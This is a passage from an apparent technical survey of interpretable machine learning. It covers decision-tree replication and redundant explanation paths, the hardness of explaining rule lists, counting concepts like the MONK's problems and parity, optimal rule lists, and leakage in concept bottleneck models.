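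In the tree with eight tests, the path through x1 and x2 supplies the attribute "x1 and x2", and both copies of the other term supply "x4 and x5". With these, the next tree needs three tests: "x1 and x2", x3, and "x4 and x5". Joining the last two gives "x3 and x4 and x5", which reduces the following tree to two tests. A combination can double in length with each round, so three rounds are enough for terms of up to eight conditions. FRINGE needs only one good copy of a term to supply the combination.

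Pagallo compared FRINGE with a standard tree algorithm on artificial concepts, most with irrelevant attributes added. Given at least 1,980 examples, FRINGE represented a random ten-term concept exactly, in a tree with one test for each term. It also found an exact tree for a multiplexer, in which three attributes select which of eight others gives the answer. As a control, Pagallo ran a version that combined randomly chosen attributes, adding as many new attributes per round as FRINGE did. This hardly changed the error or the size of the tree, so the benefit comes from where FRINGE looks for combinations, not just from having more attributes.

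FRINGE helped much less with concepts that have no short DNF. It found an exact tree for "an odd number of these four attributes is on", but with five attributes it did not significantly improve on the standard algorithm's poor results. Both algorithms also did poorly on "at least six of these eleven attributes are on". The DNFs of such counting concepts have a great many terms, and in the odd-number case no single attribute is correlated with the answer, so the first tree contains few useful fragments to join.

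In the tree with ten tests, a yes to any test settles the answer and a no leads to the next test. This is effectively a rule list, so FRINGE solves the replication problem by turning the tree into a form that suits the concept better. This helps the reader as long as the new attributes are the terms of the concept. But FRINGE can also combine and negate the attributes it has created, and in the limit it can build any function of the original attributes, including meaningless ones.

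A tree can also be highly accurate while omitting part of the concept. When a few terms were much longer than the rest, FRINGE tended to leave them out. A term with ten conditions applies to one case in 1,024 if all combinations are equally common, so omitting it adds very little error, but a reader of the tree would not learn that the term exists.

### Conditions that make no difference

A person who only wants to know why the model decided one case can ignore the copies and follow a single path, but that path can contain conditions that make no difference, as with the ten alarms. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) show this in *On Explaining Decision Trees* with the concept "x1 and x2, or x3 and x4". Its tree has six tests, and removing any of them would make it less accurate. When only x2 is off, the path is "x1 on, x2 off, x3 on, x4 on", although x3 and x4 being on is enough for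 a yes. With n attributes in pairs, the longest path to a yes tests all n, even though two are enough to determine the answer.

The extra conditions can mislead as well as distract. "x2 off" looks like part of the reason for the yes, but with this concept, turning an attribute on can never change a yes to a no. The condition is there because every case has to follow exactly one path, whereas the terms of an "or" can overlap, as when a case with all four attributes on satisfies both. The tree therefore has to add to one term the condition that the other has failed.

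What the reader wants instead is a minimal sufficient reason, which Izza and colleagues call a PI-explanation. Let v be the case, κ the model and S a set of attributes. The values of v on S are a sufficient reason if fixing them guarantees the prediction whatever the other attributes are:

$$\text{for every case } x:\quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S, \text{ then } \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

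The reason is minimal if it stops being sufficient as soon as one drops any attribute from S.

For a tree, there is a simple way to find one. A set of conditions guarantees a yes if it contradicts at least one test on every path that leads to a no. The tree for the two pairs has four such paths:

| Path to a "no" | Conditions of the case that contradict it |
|---|---|
| x1 off, x3 off | x1 on, x3 on |
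| x1 off, x3 on, x4 off | x1 on, x4 on |
| x1 on, x2 off, x3 off | x3 on |
| x1 on, x2 off, x3 on, x4 off | x4 on |

The algorithm starts with all four conditions of the case and tries to drop them one at a time. It has to keep "x4 on", the only condition that contradicts the path in the last row, and "x3 on", the only one that contradicts the path in the row above. It can drop "x2 off", which contradicts none of the paths, and then "x1 on", because "x3 on" and "x4 on" between them already contradict the paths in the first two rows. The result is "x3 on, x4 on".

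### How common redundant paths are

A path is redundant if some of its conditions could be dropped and the rest would still guarantee the prediction. Izza and colleagues counted such paths in trees from two learning programs, on datasets ranging from car ratings to email spam. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI (IAI), a commercial tool limited here to six levels of tests, and 46.9% in trees from ITI, an older program whose trees grew much deeper. The redundant paths covered 20.1% of all possible combinations of attribute values in the IAI trees and 37.7% in the ITI trees. Every combination counts equally in these coverage figures, so the share of real cases on redundant paths could be higher or lower.

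Redundancy differed greatly between datasets. In IAI's tree for the car ratings, 86% of the 22 paths were redundant, and on average 45% of the conditions on those paths were unnecessary. In its tree for recognising letters of the alphabet, only 1% of the 64 paths were redundant.

A smaller tree doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved this by generalizing the ten-alarm concept to any number of alarms. Whichever alarm the tree tests first, an "on" settles the answer, and an "off" leaves the same problem with one fewer alarm. Every exact tree that avoids pointless tests is therefore a chain that tests the alarms in some order, and it has the same overlong path. Such a tree contains no copies, so a concept can produce redundant paths without replication.

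Redundant paths also occur in optimal trees. Five of the nine paths in GOSDT's tree for Monk 2 are redundant, compared with ten of the 16 in CART's. In another optimal tree, one path has five conditions when two would be enough. Izza and colleagues also checked 24 trees printed in textbooks and papers, and each had at least one redundant path. In a 20-leaf tree from a medical application, 13 paths were redundant. The researchers warn that unnecessary conditions could keep a physician from concentrating on the symptoms that matter.

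The gap is largest in deep trees. One path in a tree for a thyroid dataset has 40 tests, while its minimal reasons involve five or six attributes. Part of the difference arises because a deep path can test the same attribute several times, but a reason lists it once. For example, a path with 16 tests in a tree that predicts income from 12 attributes must test some attributes more than once. Its minimal reasons still need eight attributes, so removing the redundancy doesn't always produce a short reason.

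### Computing the reason instead of reading it

Trees can still be explained despite these results, because the procedure for dropping conditions is fast. In the worst case, the time to explain one prediction grows with the square of the tree's size. In the experiments, removing the redundancy from a whole tree took 0.06 seconds on average for IAI and 0.29 seconds for ITI. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees do need explaining, and that they deserve to be called interpretable because rigorous explanations can be computed quickly, not because their paths are short.

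This is a minor concession when the tree is small, because anyone can check the reason "x3 on, x4 on" by following both branches wherever the tree tests x1 or x2 and confirming that they reach only yes leaves. ITI's tree for a set of bank data has 734 paths, so a reader would have to trust the program.

The concession is larger in principle, because the printed tree is then no longer what makes the model understandable. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, mention that fast algorithms also exist for explaining naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply one probability per attribute and have no paths to read. If the standard is fast explanation, a tree has no advantage over such a model.

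A computed reason also explains only one decision. For either-or concepts, though, collecting the reasons can recover the whole concept. The tree for five pairs has 31 yes leaves, but the minimal reasons for their paths are just the five pairs. Together these pairs form the DNF, so the reader ends up reading a DNF instead of the tree.

In trees learned from real data, a path can have many minimal reasons. In one of the deep trees, a path with ten tests had 39, each with two to four attributes. A program that reports only one gives a true but partial answer, and the user may not suspect there are others. A minimal reason is also not necessarily the shortest. In an example from Izza and colleagues, "x1 on, x3 on" and "x2 on, x3 on, x4 on" are both minimal reasons for the same prediction. Finding the reason with the fewest conditions is NP-hard even for trees.

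### Rules that interact

A rule list avoids the copies, but its decisions are harder to explain because each rule depends on the ones before it. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give this example: if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, answer no; otherwise, if x3 is not 1, answer yes; otherwise, answer no. When all three values are 1, the first rule applies and the answer is no. But x3 = 1 is a shorter sufficient reason for that answer, even though x3 doesn't occur in the first rule. If the first rule didn't apply, x3 = 1 would rule out the second, and the default answer would also be no.

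In a long list, such interactions can be very hard to trace. Even finding out whether a rule list ever returns yes is NP-complete. Any puzzle made up of requirements of the form "at least one of these conditions must hold" can be written as a rule list. Each requirement becomes a rule that returns no when all its conditions fail, and the default is yes. The list then returns yes exactly for the puzzle's solutions, so a fast way to find a yes would solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. With a tree, one only has to look for a yes leaf. By a related argument, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that no algorithm can find minimal sufficient reasons for rule lists in polynomial time unless P = NP, in which case all these puzzles could be solved quickly. Unordered rule sets are similarly hard to explain.

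These results describe the worst case, and the problem was much easier in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 rule lists with up to 2,055 rules and gave the explanation problem to a SAT solver, a program built for logic problems of this kind. On a laptop, the solver found every minimal reason for every case in the data within half an hour per list. Most cases had only one minimal reason. For some datasets the reasons were long, averaging up to 15.8 conditions. The experiment left out algorithms that produce lists of just a couple of rules, since such lists give the solver little to do. The difficulty therefore mainly concerns lists that are already too long for a person to read.

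In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) asked when a person can take a printed rule as the reason without further computation. They studied unordered rule sets, and treated a tree as a rule set with one rule per path. For rules that fix attributes to particular values, they proved that a rule is a minimal sufficient reason if no two rules with different answers can apply to the same case and the rule has no redundant condition. A condition is redundant if the rule's other conditions imply it. For example, "over 10 years old" is redundant alongside "has a salary" if only adults have salaries. A condition is also redundant if other rules with the same answer already cover every case the rule would gain without it. "x2 off" is redundant for this second reason, because the path "x1 on, x2 on" also leads to a yes.

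Trees never contain conflicting rules, but they often contain redundant conditions. Siala and colleagues found conditions made redundant by other paths in 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used library that chooses splits greedily. On average, a third of the conditions in those trees were redundant in this way. Such redundancy was less common in trees from IAI, which searches for optimal trees. It appeared in 135 of 177 trees, and the average share of redundant conditions was 10%.

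Rule sets from the programs Orange and Boomer, by contrast, contained hardly any redundant conditions, but many of their rules conflicted. About 50% of the pairs of rules with different answers in Orange's rule sets, and 99% in Boomer's, could apply to the same case. Boomer is designed to combine many overlapping rules to gain accuracy. But a case that matches a rule in such a set won't necessarily get that rule's answer.

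## Counting concepts in rule lists

Rule lists avoid the repeated branches of a decision tree, which helps when an either-or concept has few terms. But a concept that depends on how many conditions hold, rather than which ones, can have hundreds or thousands of terms.

### The second MONK's problem

The best-known example is from *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991), which compared 19 learning programs on three small tasks about robots. Each robot has six attributes, and in the second task a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of them have their first value. The first values are a round head, a round body, a smile, a sword in the hand, a red jacket and a tie. A robot with a round head and a tie belongs if it has none of the other four, but not if its jacket is also red.

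There are 432 possible robots. The programs learned from 169 of them, all correctly labelled, and were tested on all 432. Since 142 robots belong to the class, a program that always answers "no" is right 67.1% of the time.

| Program | Form of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (always "no") | none | 67.1% |
| ID3 | tree | 67.9% |
| CN2 | rule list | 69.0% |
| AQR | unordered rules | 79.7% |
| Assistant Professional | tree with two-way tests | 81.3% |
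| AQ17-HCI | rules with many invented attributes | 93.1% |
| AQ17-DCI | rules with a counting attribute | 100% |
| Backpropagation | neural network | 100% |

CN2's rule list classified only about eight more robots correctly than always answering "no" would. In a second run of ID3, another participant got a tree with 95 leaves and an accuracy of 66.7%, slightly worse than always answering "no". Even this accuracy overstates how well the tree handles new robots, because the test included the training robots. An unpruned tree normally gets all of those right when the data contain no errors. If this one did, it was right on 119 of the other 263 robots, or 45%.

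Careless use probably doesn't explain these results, because advocates of each method ran the programs. Cestnik, Kononenko and Bratko, who ran Assistant Professional, worked out the concept themselves by studying the test robots. They could state it in one line, but they called it extremely complicated for a system that learns trees.

### Counting the terms

An attribute is "on" if it has its first value. Switching any one attribute of a robot in the class on or off changes the count, so the robot no longer belongs to the class. Every term of the DNF therefore has to mention all six attributes, and each term covers the robots in which one particular pair of attributes is on. There are 15 such pairs, so the formula has 15 terms of six conditions. This assumes the language allows conditions such as "the jacket is not red". If it only allows conditions such as "the jacket is green", each term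 covers a single robot and the formula needs 142 terms.

The smallest exact tree that tests whether one attribute at a time has its first value has 41 leaves. Assistant Professional could use such tests, but its tree had 57 leaves and still misclassified 81 robots. It had too few training examples to find the correct tree. For example, only four robots have a round head, a red jacket and no other attribute at its first value, and on average fewer than two of them would be in the training set. Džeroski, who ran the rule learner mFOIL, blamed its 69.2% accuracy on the small number of examples for each term and on the program's bias toward short rules.

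GOSDT produced its nine-leaf tree for this same task, Monk 2. The tree is far too small to express the concept, and it is only six percentage points more accurate than always answering "no".

The number of terms grows quickly with the number of attributes. For "at least six of these eleven attributes are on", consider the cases with exactly six on. No term can cover two of them. It could only require the attributes that are on in both, which are at most five, so it would also cover a case with too few on. The formula therefore needs a separate term for each choice of six attributes:

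$$\binom{11}{6} = 462.$$

This is one of the concepts on which FRINGE did poorly. As with the switches, the odd-number concept, which computer scientists call parity, needs 2^(n−1) terms for n attributes, or 1,024 terms for eleven attributes.

Rule lists are more flexible than DNFs because earlier rules can remove exceptions, but a rule list for parity is still long. If the first rule left out an attribute, it would give the same answer to two cases that differ only in that attribute, although one has an odd number of attributes on and the other an even number. The first rule must therefore mention every attribute, so it decides only one case. Later rules can be a little shorter because the first rule has already dealt with an exception. *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* (Rossman, 2020) gives a bound on how much larger a tree can be than the shortest rule list for the same concept.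 Since a parity tree over n attributes has 2^n leaves, the bound implies that rule lists for parity also grow exponentially with n.

### Size and width

"Exactly two of six" can also be written as a rule list with the exceptions first. The first 20 rules, one for each set of three attributes, output "no" if all three are on. The next 15 rules, one for each pair, output "yes" if both are on. The default is "no".

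*Decision list compression by mild random restrictions* (Lovett, Wu and Zhang, 2020) measures a rule list by its size (the number of rules, including the default) and its width (the largest number of conditions in any rule). The list with the exceptions first has size 36 and width 3, while a list made from the DNF has size 16 and width 6. Both contain 90 conditions. The longer list may well be easier to read, because its pattern ("any three, no; any two, yes") is closer to the concept.

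Lovett and colleagues studied how far one can reduce either measure if the new list may give a different answer in a small share ε of cases, with all combinations of values equally common. Reducing the width is simple. A rule with w conditions applies to one case in 2^w, so in a list with m rules one can delete every rule that has more than

$$\log_2(m/\varepsilon)$$

conditions. With 100 rules and an allowed error of 1%, no rule needs more than 13 conditions.

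Reducing the size is harder. The method is to keep the rules that decide the most cases and delete the rest. Lovett and colleagues proved that for a list of width w it is enough to keep

$$\left(2+\frac{1}{w}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(w)}$$

rules, where O(w) stands for at most a constant times w. This number depends on neither the number of attributes nor the length of the original list. They also proved that no general method can do better, apart from the constant.

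A shortened rule list for a counting concept may be accurate even though it leaves the concept out entirely. With 20 attributes, the exceptions-first list for "exactly two are on" has 1,331 rules, none with more than three conditions. Only 190 of the roughly one million combinations have exactly two attributes on, so shortening the list to the single default rule "no" gives the wrong answer for just 0.02% of combinations.

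For parity, the theorem doesn't usefully reduce the number of rules, because the width has to equal the number of attributes. With ten attributes, a list made from the DNF has 512 rules before the default, and each decides one case in 1,024. Allowing an error of 1% makes it possible to delete only ten of them.

### Adding a count to the vocabulary

AQ17-DCI solved the second MONK's problem by building new attributes before it learned any rules. It tries arithmetic combinations of numerical attributes and a list of functions that apply to a whole case, such as the largest value, the average and the number of attributes with a given value. It scores new attributes by how well they separate the classes and keeps those above a threshold. For the robots it kept "#VarEQ(1)", the number of attributes that have value 1. It could then define the class with the single condition "#VarEQ(1) = 2", and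 it classified every robot correctly.

The counting function was already on the program's default list, so the program only had to select it as useful. The rule's success also depended on how the creators of the task had numbered the values. "Round", "yes", "sword" and "red" were all numbered 1 because they came first in their lists. If the creators had listed blue before red, "#VarEQ(1)" would have counted blue jackets, and the same one-condition rule would have been wrong.

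AQ17-HCI, a related program, had no counting function. It learned some rules, combined the best of them into new attributes, and learned again using these attributes. Its final description has ten rules and scored 93.1%, far better than CN2, but the rules refer to dozens of invented attributes. One of these, c41, holds if c15 and c28 are both false, and c15 holds if the robot is smiling and its jacket is not red. To understand a rule that uses c41, a reader has to look up each definition in turn, and the fully expanded rule still does not contain a count.

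The number of rules or conditions is therefore a poor measure of readability unless one also counts the definitions of the new attributes. "#VarEQ(1)" is still short when its definition is included. The definition takes one sentence and a table of which values have the number 1, and it stays the same however many attributes there are.

A short definition may not be enough to make a concept understandable. A count is easiest to understand when the things counted belong together, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis if a patient has at least a certain number of listed symptoms. A sword and a round head have nothing in common except that both are on the list. A reader could apply the rule correctly to any robot without knowing why anyone would group robots this way. Here, that is not a flaw in the model, because the concept itself is arbitrary.

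The new attribute also shortens the model, but it doesn't shorten the explanation of a single decision in terms of the original attributes. If a robot belongs to the class, changing any of its six attributes would change the answer, so the only sufficient reason lists all six. For "at least six of eleven", any six attributes that are on form a sufficient reason. But a case with eight on has 28 such reasons, and giving only one would suggest that its six attributes matter more than the other two.

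### Tests and scores that count

One can also change the native form so that every test can count conditions, instead of adding a particular count as an attribute. An m-of-n test holds if at least m of n listed conditions hold, so it is an "and" when m is n and an "or" when m is 1. *Constructive Induction of M-of-N Terms* (Murphy and Pazzani, 1991) used such tests as the nodes of decision trees in a system called ID2-of-3.

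Some long models become very short when a rule can test how many attributes are on. "At least six of eleven" takes one test instead of 462 terms. "Exactly two of six" takes a list of two rules: if at least three are on, no; otherwise, if at least two are on, yes; otherwise, no. Parity over ten attributes takes ten rules, which go down from "at least ten" to "at least one" with alternating answers, a pattern a reader would probably notice.

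Finding a good test is harder because there are so many. With 20 on/off attributes, a test can require each attribute to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out, and the test also needs a value for m. That makes about 46 billion possible tests. Murphy and Pazzani therefore build their tests greedily and may miss the right combination.

Another AQ program, AQ17-FCLS, can express counts because its rules apply when a given share of their conditions hold. It described the robots outside the class exactly with two rules, one for at least three attributes on and one for at least five off. But it had no way to express "neither of these rules applies", so it wrote 18 more rules for the members and recognised only 85.2% of them. A rule list could have covered all the members with a default after the first two rules.

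Scoring systems go a step further by giving each condition its own number of points. A typical medical score adds up the points and compares the total with a threshold. In mathematical terms this is a linear threshold function, which answers "yes" if

$$w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n > 0.$$

Each x is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the points, and w₀ sets the threshold. An m-of-n test is a score with one point per condition.

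A single score with one threshold cannot express "exactly two of six". Suppose a round head is the only one of the six features present. Adding a tie changes the answer from "no" to "yes", so the tie must have positive points. If the head and body are both round and no other feature is present, adding a tie changes the answer from "yes" to "no", so the tie must have negative points. The score works if a table translates totals into answers, with "yes" for a total of two and "no" for everything else. A backpropagation network can do something similar. One unit can detect "at least two", another can detect "at least three", and the output can subtract the second from the first.

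### A concept that defeats lists of weighted sums

A simple counting concept can require an exponentially long rule list, even when the conditions can be arbitrary weighted sums. *Lower bounds for linear decision lists* (Chattopadhyay, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a majority of parities. Suppose two people each answer the same n yes/no questions, and the concept is "they disagree on more than half of them". The parity of their two answers to a question shows whether they disagree on it, and the majority counts the disagreements. For large enough n, any rule list with weighted-sum conditions needs at least 2^(0.18n) rules to express this concept.

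We can see why in a table with a row for every set of answers the first person could give and a column for every set the second could give. A weighted sum adds a contribution from the row to a contribution from the column. If we sort the rows and columns so that the largest contributions come first, then whenever the condition holds in a cell, it also holds in every cell above it and to its left.

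In a list of k rules, the first condition therefore either holds throughout a block containing at least 1/k of the rows and 1/k of the columns, or fails throughout a block containing all but about 1/k of each. In the first case, the whole block gets one answer. In the second, the same argument applies to the next rule inside that block. Even if every condition fails in this way, the default still covers a block with at least 1/k of the rows and columns. So a list of k rules can only express concepts that have a single-answer block of that size.

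The disagreement concept has only tiny blocks of this kind, because any two large collections of answer sheets include a pair that mostly agrees and a pair that mostly disagrees. For 100 questions, the exact form of the bound gives about 3.5 million rules.

Adding an attribute for each question, "the two answers differ", reduces the concept to a single m-of-n test. As with the robots, the fix is short once someone knows which attribute to add. A neural network with one hidden layer can also express the concept, using two hidden units per question, or 200 for the 100 questions.

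No fixed vocabulary of conditions can express every concept as a short rule list. Ten on/off attributes allow 2^1024 different concepts. Even with a stock of a million conditions, lists of up to 48 rules can express only a tiny fraction of them. Most of those concepts are arbitrary tables that nobody would want to learn, so it matters more whether a vocabulary suits the concepts that occur in a given field.

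### Optimal rule lists

Rule learners now search far better than CN2 did in 1991. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe CORELS, which takes a fixed stock of conditions and finds the rule list that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda K.$$

K is the number of rules, not counting the default, and λ is the penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to prevent errors on at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding.

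CORELS builds lists from the top. Later rules cannot undo the errors of the first few, so those errors plus the penalties so far are the minimum total for any list that begins with the same rules. If this minimum is no better than the total for the best list found so far, CORELS discards all those lists. When no lists remain to be checked, the best one found is proved optimal. On criminal records from Florida, CORELS found a list of three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that was about as accurate as COMPAS.

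The proof covers only lists made from the given conditions, so it does not change the term counts. Suppose that CORELS trains on all 432 robots with λ = 0.01 and is given the conditions for both exact lists. The 15 rules from the DNF make no errors and have a penalty of 15%. This list is not optimal, because three of its rules decide only four robots each (0.93% of the total), and deleting them lowers the objective to 14.8%. The exceptions-first list does worse, since its 35 rules have a penalty of 35%, which is more than the 32.9% error of always answering "no".

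Angelino and colleagues proved that every rule in an optimal list must decide at least a share λ of the training cases, and that the list can have at most 1/(2λ) rules, or 50 for λ = 0.01. These limits keep the lists readable and speed up the search. They also exclude an exact list for parity over ten attributes, because the first rule of such a list would decide only about 0.1% of the cases.

An optimality proof still helps diagnose a poor rule list. If CORELS proves that no list from the same stock does better than the one a greedy program returned, the search is not the cause. This may be common, since *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) notes that greedy methods often turn out to be optimal or nearly so once someone computes the optimum.

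Most successors of CORELS change what counts as the best list or how many lists the program returns. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find all the nearly optimal lists, so a person can choose the most sensible one, but all these lists use the same conditions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that minimise the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules. For "exactly two of six", the two exact lists would tie on this measure because each has 90 conditions.

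The same survey describes a method that does change the native form. It creates rules during the search and adds up their weighted votes, so its models can represent counts. "At least six of eleven" then takes eleven rules with one condition each. "Exactly two of six" takes 21 short rules, which add three points for each attribute that is on and subtract two for each pair that are both on. The model gives "yes" if the total is above 3.5. It is exact and much shorter than the lists with 90 conditions, but a reader would have to calculate the total for each possible count to see that only a count of two gives "yes".

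## Missing concepts in a concept bottleneck model

Trees and rule lists work on attributes that somebody has already recorded. A photograph contains only pixels, with no recorded attribute such as "red wings", and a rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a reader. A concept bottleneck model instead uses a neural network to predict a set of concepts that people have chosen and named. A simple second stage then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on two tasks. One model predicted ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, from a knee x-ray and used them to grade the severity of arthritis. The other predicted 112 traits of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and used them to identify its species.

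In this literature, a "concept" is one of the named items between the input and the answer, and the answer is called the label. The model has to capture the label using the named concepts as its vocabulary. This vocabulary may be insufficient, as it was for the learner that had no words for the shapes of blocks. A decision tree that lacks a necessary attribute makes errors, which at least suggest that something is missing, but a concept bottleneck model can lack a necessary concept and still be accurate.

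### Training the two stages

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the network learns to predict the true concepts from the images, and the second stage separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts. Sequential training keeps the same network but trains the second stage on the network's predicted concepts. Joint training adjusts both stages together to minimise

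$$\text{label loss} + \lambda \times \text{concept loss},$$

where a small λ gives priority to the label.

The designer also has to decide whether to pass hard or soft concept values between the stages. Hard values are 0 or 1, and soft values are probabilities such as 0.93 or the raw scores behind them.

On the birds, the jointly trained model got the species wrong in 19.9% of photographs, compared with 24.0% for the independently trained model and 17.5% for an ordinary network without named concepts. Each concept model got only about 3% of the individual concepts wrong on average. Joint training therefore seemed to provide readable concepts with little loss of accuracy. Koh and colleagues noted that joint training can change the concepts to improve label prediction, and later work showed how much it can change them.

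### A label that depends on a third concept

Suppose a bird belongs to a species if it has at least two of three marks: red wings, a long beak and a striped tail. Each mark occurs in half of all birds, independently of the others, but the annotators recorded only the wings and the beak. When a bird has exactly one of these two marks, whether it belongs to the species depends on its tail. A model that uses only the two recorded concepts can do no better than chance on those birds, so its accuracy is at most 75%.

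The network can do better with soft values. For example, it can give an absent mark the value 0.02 and a present mark 0.90, and add 0.08 to both values when the tail is striped. The second stage adds the two values and answers "yes" if the total is above 1.

| Named marks present | Total with a plain tail | Total with a striped tail |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| One | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Both | 1.80 | 1.96 |

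This model classifies every bird correctly. Its concept accuracy is also 100%, because rounding each value to 0 or 1 gives the correct concept. The second stage looks like a rule that requires both red wings and a long beak, but the tail determines the result in half of the cases. Researchers use the term "leakage" when a concept value carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

Joint training favors this arrangement. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Without the tail, the label loss is at least 0.35 on average, and leakage can remove nearly all of it. The inexact concept values add only 0.13 to the concept loss, so leakage lowers the total loss when λ is 1. An offset smaller than 0.08 would add even less to the concept loss, although the second stage would need larger weights to detect it. Raising λ therefore discourages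 leakage but doesn't rule it out.

### Experiments with too few concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with the same structure in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The label was whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, and the named concepts covered only two of the numbers. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A network that received the true values of both concepts reached 0.875, while a jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999. Each of the bottleneck model's two concept values also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75 (chance is 0.5).

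Leakage also occurs when the network never sees the label while it learns the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model sequentially to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed all fours and fives from the data. Both concepts were then false for every image, so the accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The predicted probability of a 4 depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it preserves some information about the image's appearance.

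A concept bottleneck model can also predict labels from meaningless concepts. In another digit experiment, each concept was which side of a random plane an image fell on. With 100 of these concepts, soft values gave 92.4% accuracy and hard values gave 78.3%. A model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its named concepts have anything to do with the label.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee x-rays with one named concept at a time. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. The oracle's typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained model's error was between 0.44 and 0.50 with any single concept and 0.42 with all ten. A value named after one clinical finding therefore gave the second stage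 almost as much information about the grade as all ten values together. Independent and sequential training gave errors much closer to the oracle's.

Leakage can also occur when no concept is missing. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found it in the bird models even though the 112 concepts are enough to determine the species. With λ at 0.01, joint training identified the species correctly in 82.1% of the photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1%. For a hard model, the figures were 79.5% and 68.0%, respectively. Havasi and colleagues attribute the hard model's lower species accuracy to its concept network, which predicts each concept separately and so cannot express that two concepts, such as fur and scales, never occur together. With soft values, the second stage can learn to compensate for this.

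### Correcting a concept value

A major attraction of these models is that users can correct them. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur, she can change the bone spur value and the second stage will update the grade. Researchers call this an intervention. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially.

But a correction also erases any other information the value carried. In the constructed example, a bird with red wings, a short beak and a plain tail has a total of 0.92, so the model correctly predicts "no". If a user confirms that the wings are red by changing 0.90 to 1, the total rises to 1.02 and the prediction becomes "yes". In a hard model, confirming a correct value does not change the prediction. If the user enters the true values of both concepts for every bird, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

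Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, a group at a time. The hard models and the independently trained soft model improved, but the sequential and joint soft models soon got worse and still made mistakes when every concept was correct. This test exposes leakage even when the missing concept is unknown, but it requires cases with annotated concepts.

### Measuring leakage

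*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using the true concepts. In the constructed example, that is 25 percentage points. Another measure, concept-to-label leakage (CTL), looks at one concept at a time:

$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

y is the label, c is the true concept and ĉ is its predicted value. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. In the example, the true wing colour removes 19% of the uncertainty and the soft wing value removes 50%, so the CTL is 0.31.

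A low CTL score does not guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found the lowest score, 0.002, in one that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested three hard and three soft designs on three image collections, with an ordinary network for comparison. The table shows the range of label accuracy for each group.

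| Images | Concepts per class | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 0.56 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 0.25 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 4 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has 40 named concepts for 158 classes, and a model given their true values reached only about 12% accuracy. The soft models were about six times as accurate and got 98–99% of the concepts right. A model can therefore score very well on both class and concept accuracy while getting most of its class accuracy from something other than the named concepts. The hard models had almost no leakage by the CTL measure.

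*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether the concepts explain the predictions on the birds, even though the hard and soft models are about equally accurate there. The standard version of the data gives every photograph of a species the same concepts, decided by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, the data lists black wings even for a crow whose wings are hidden. A network can therefore recognise the species first and then output that species' list of concepts. Hard values do not prevent this, since eight yes/no values are enough to distinguish 200 species. CTL does not detect this shortcut when the true concepts come from the same majority vote, because they also identify the species.

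The original annotations, which describe each photograph separately, agree with the majority-vote concepts only about 82% of the time. Models that match the majority vote much more often must be predicting traits that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture. Classifiers that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the original annotations identified at most 37.5% of the birds. A single online worker annotated each photograph and made mistakes, so this figure is not a strict ceiling, but it is far below the 70% or more that bottleneck models commonly report. When the researchers restricted a network to small patches of the image, the accuracy of identifying species from its concept values fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the network often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail.

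Many recent models compute concepts from the output of a pretrained image network, and some of these do not depend on their concepts at all. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that if both stages are linear, they combine into one:

$$W_f\,(W_c\,z) = (W_f W_c)\,z = Wz.$$

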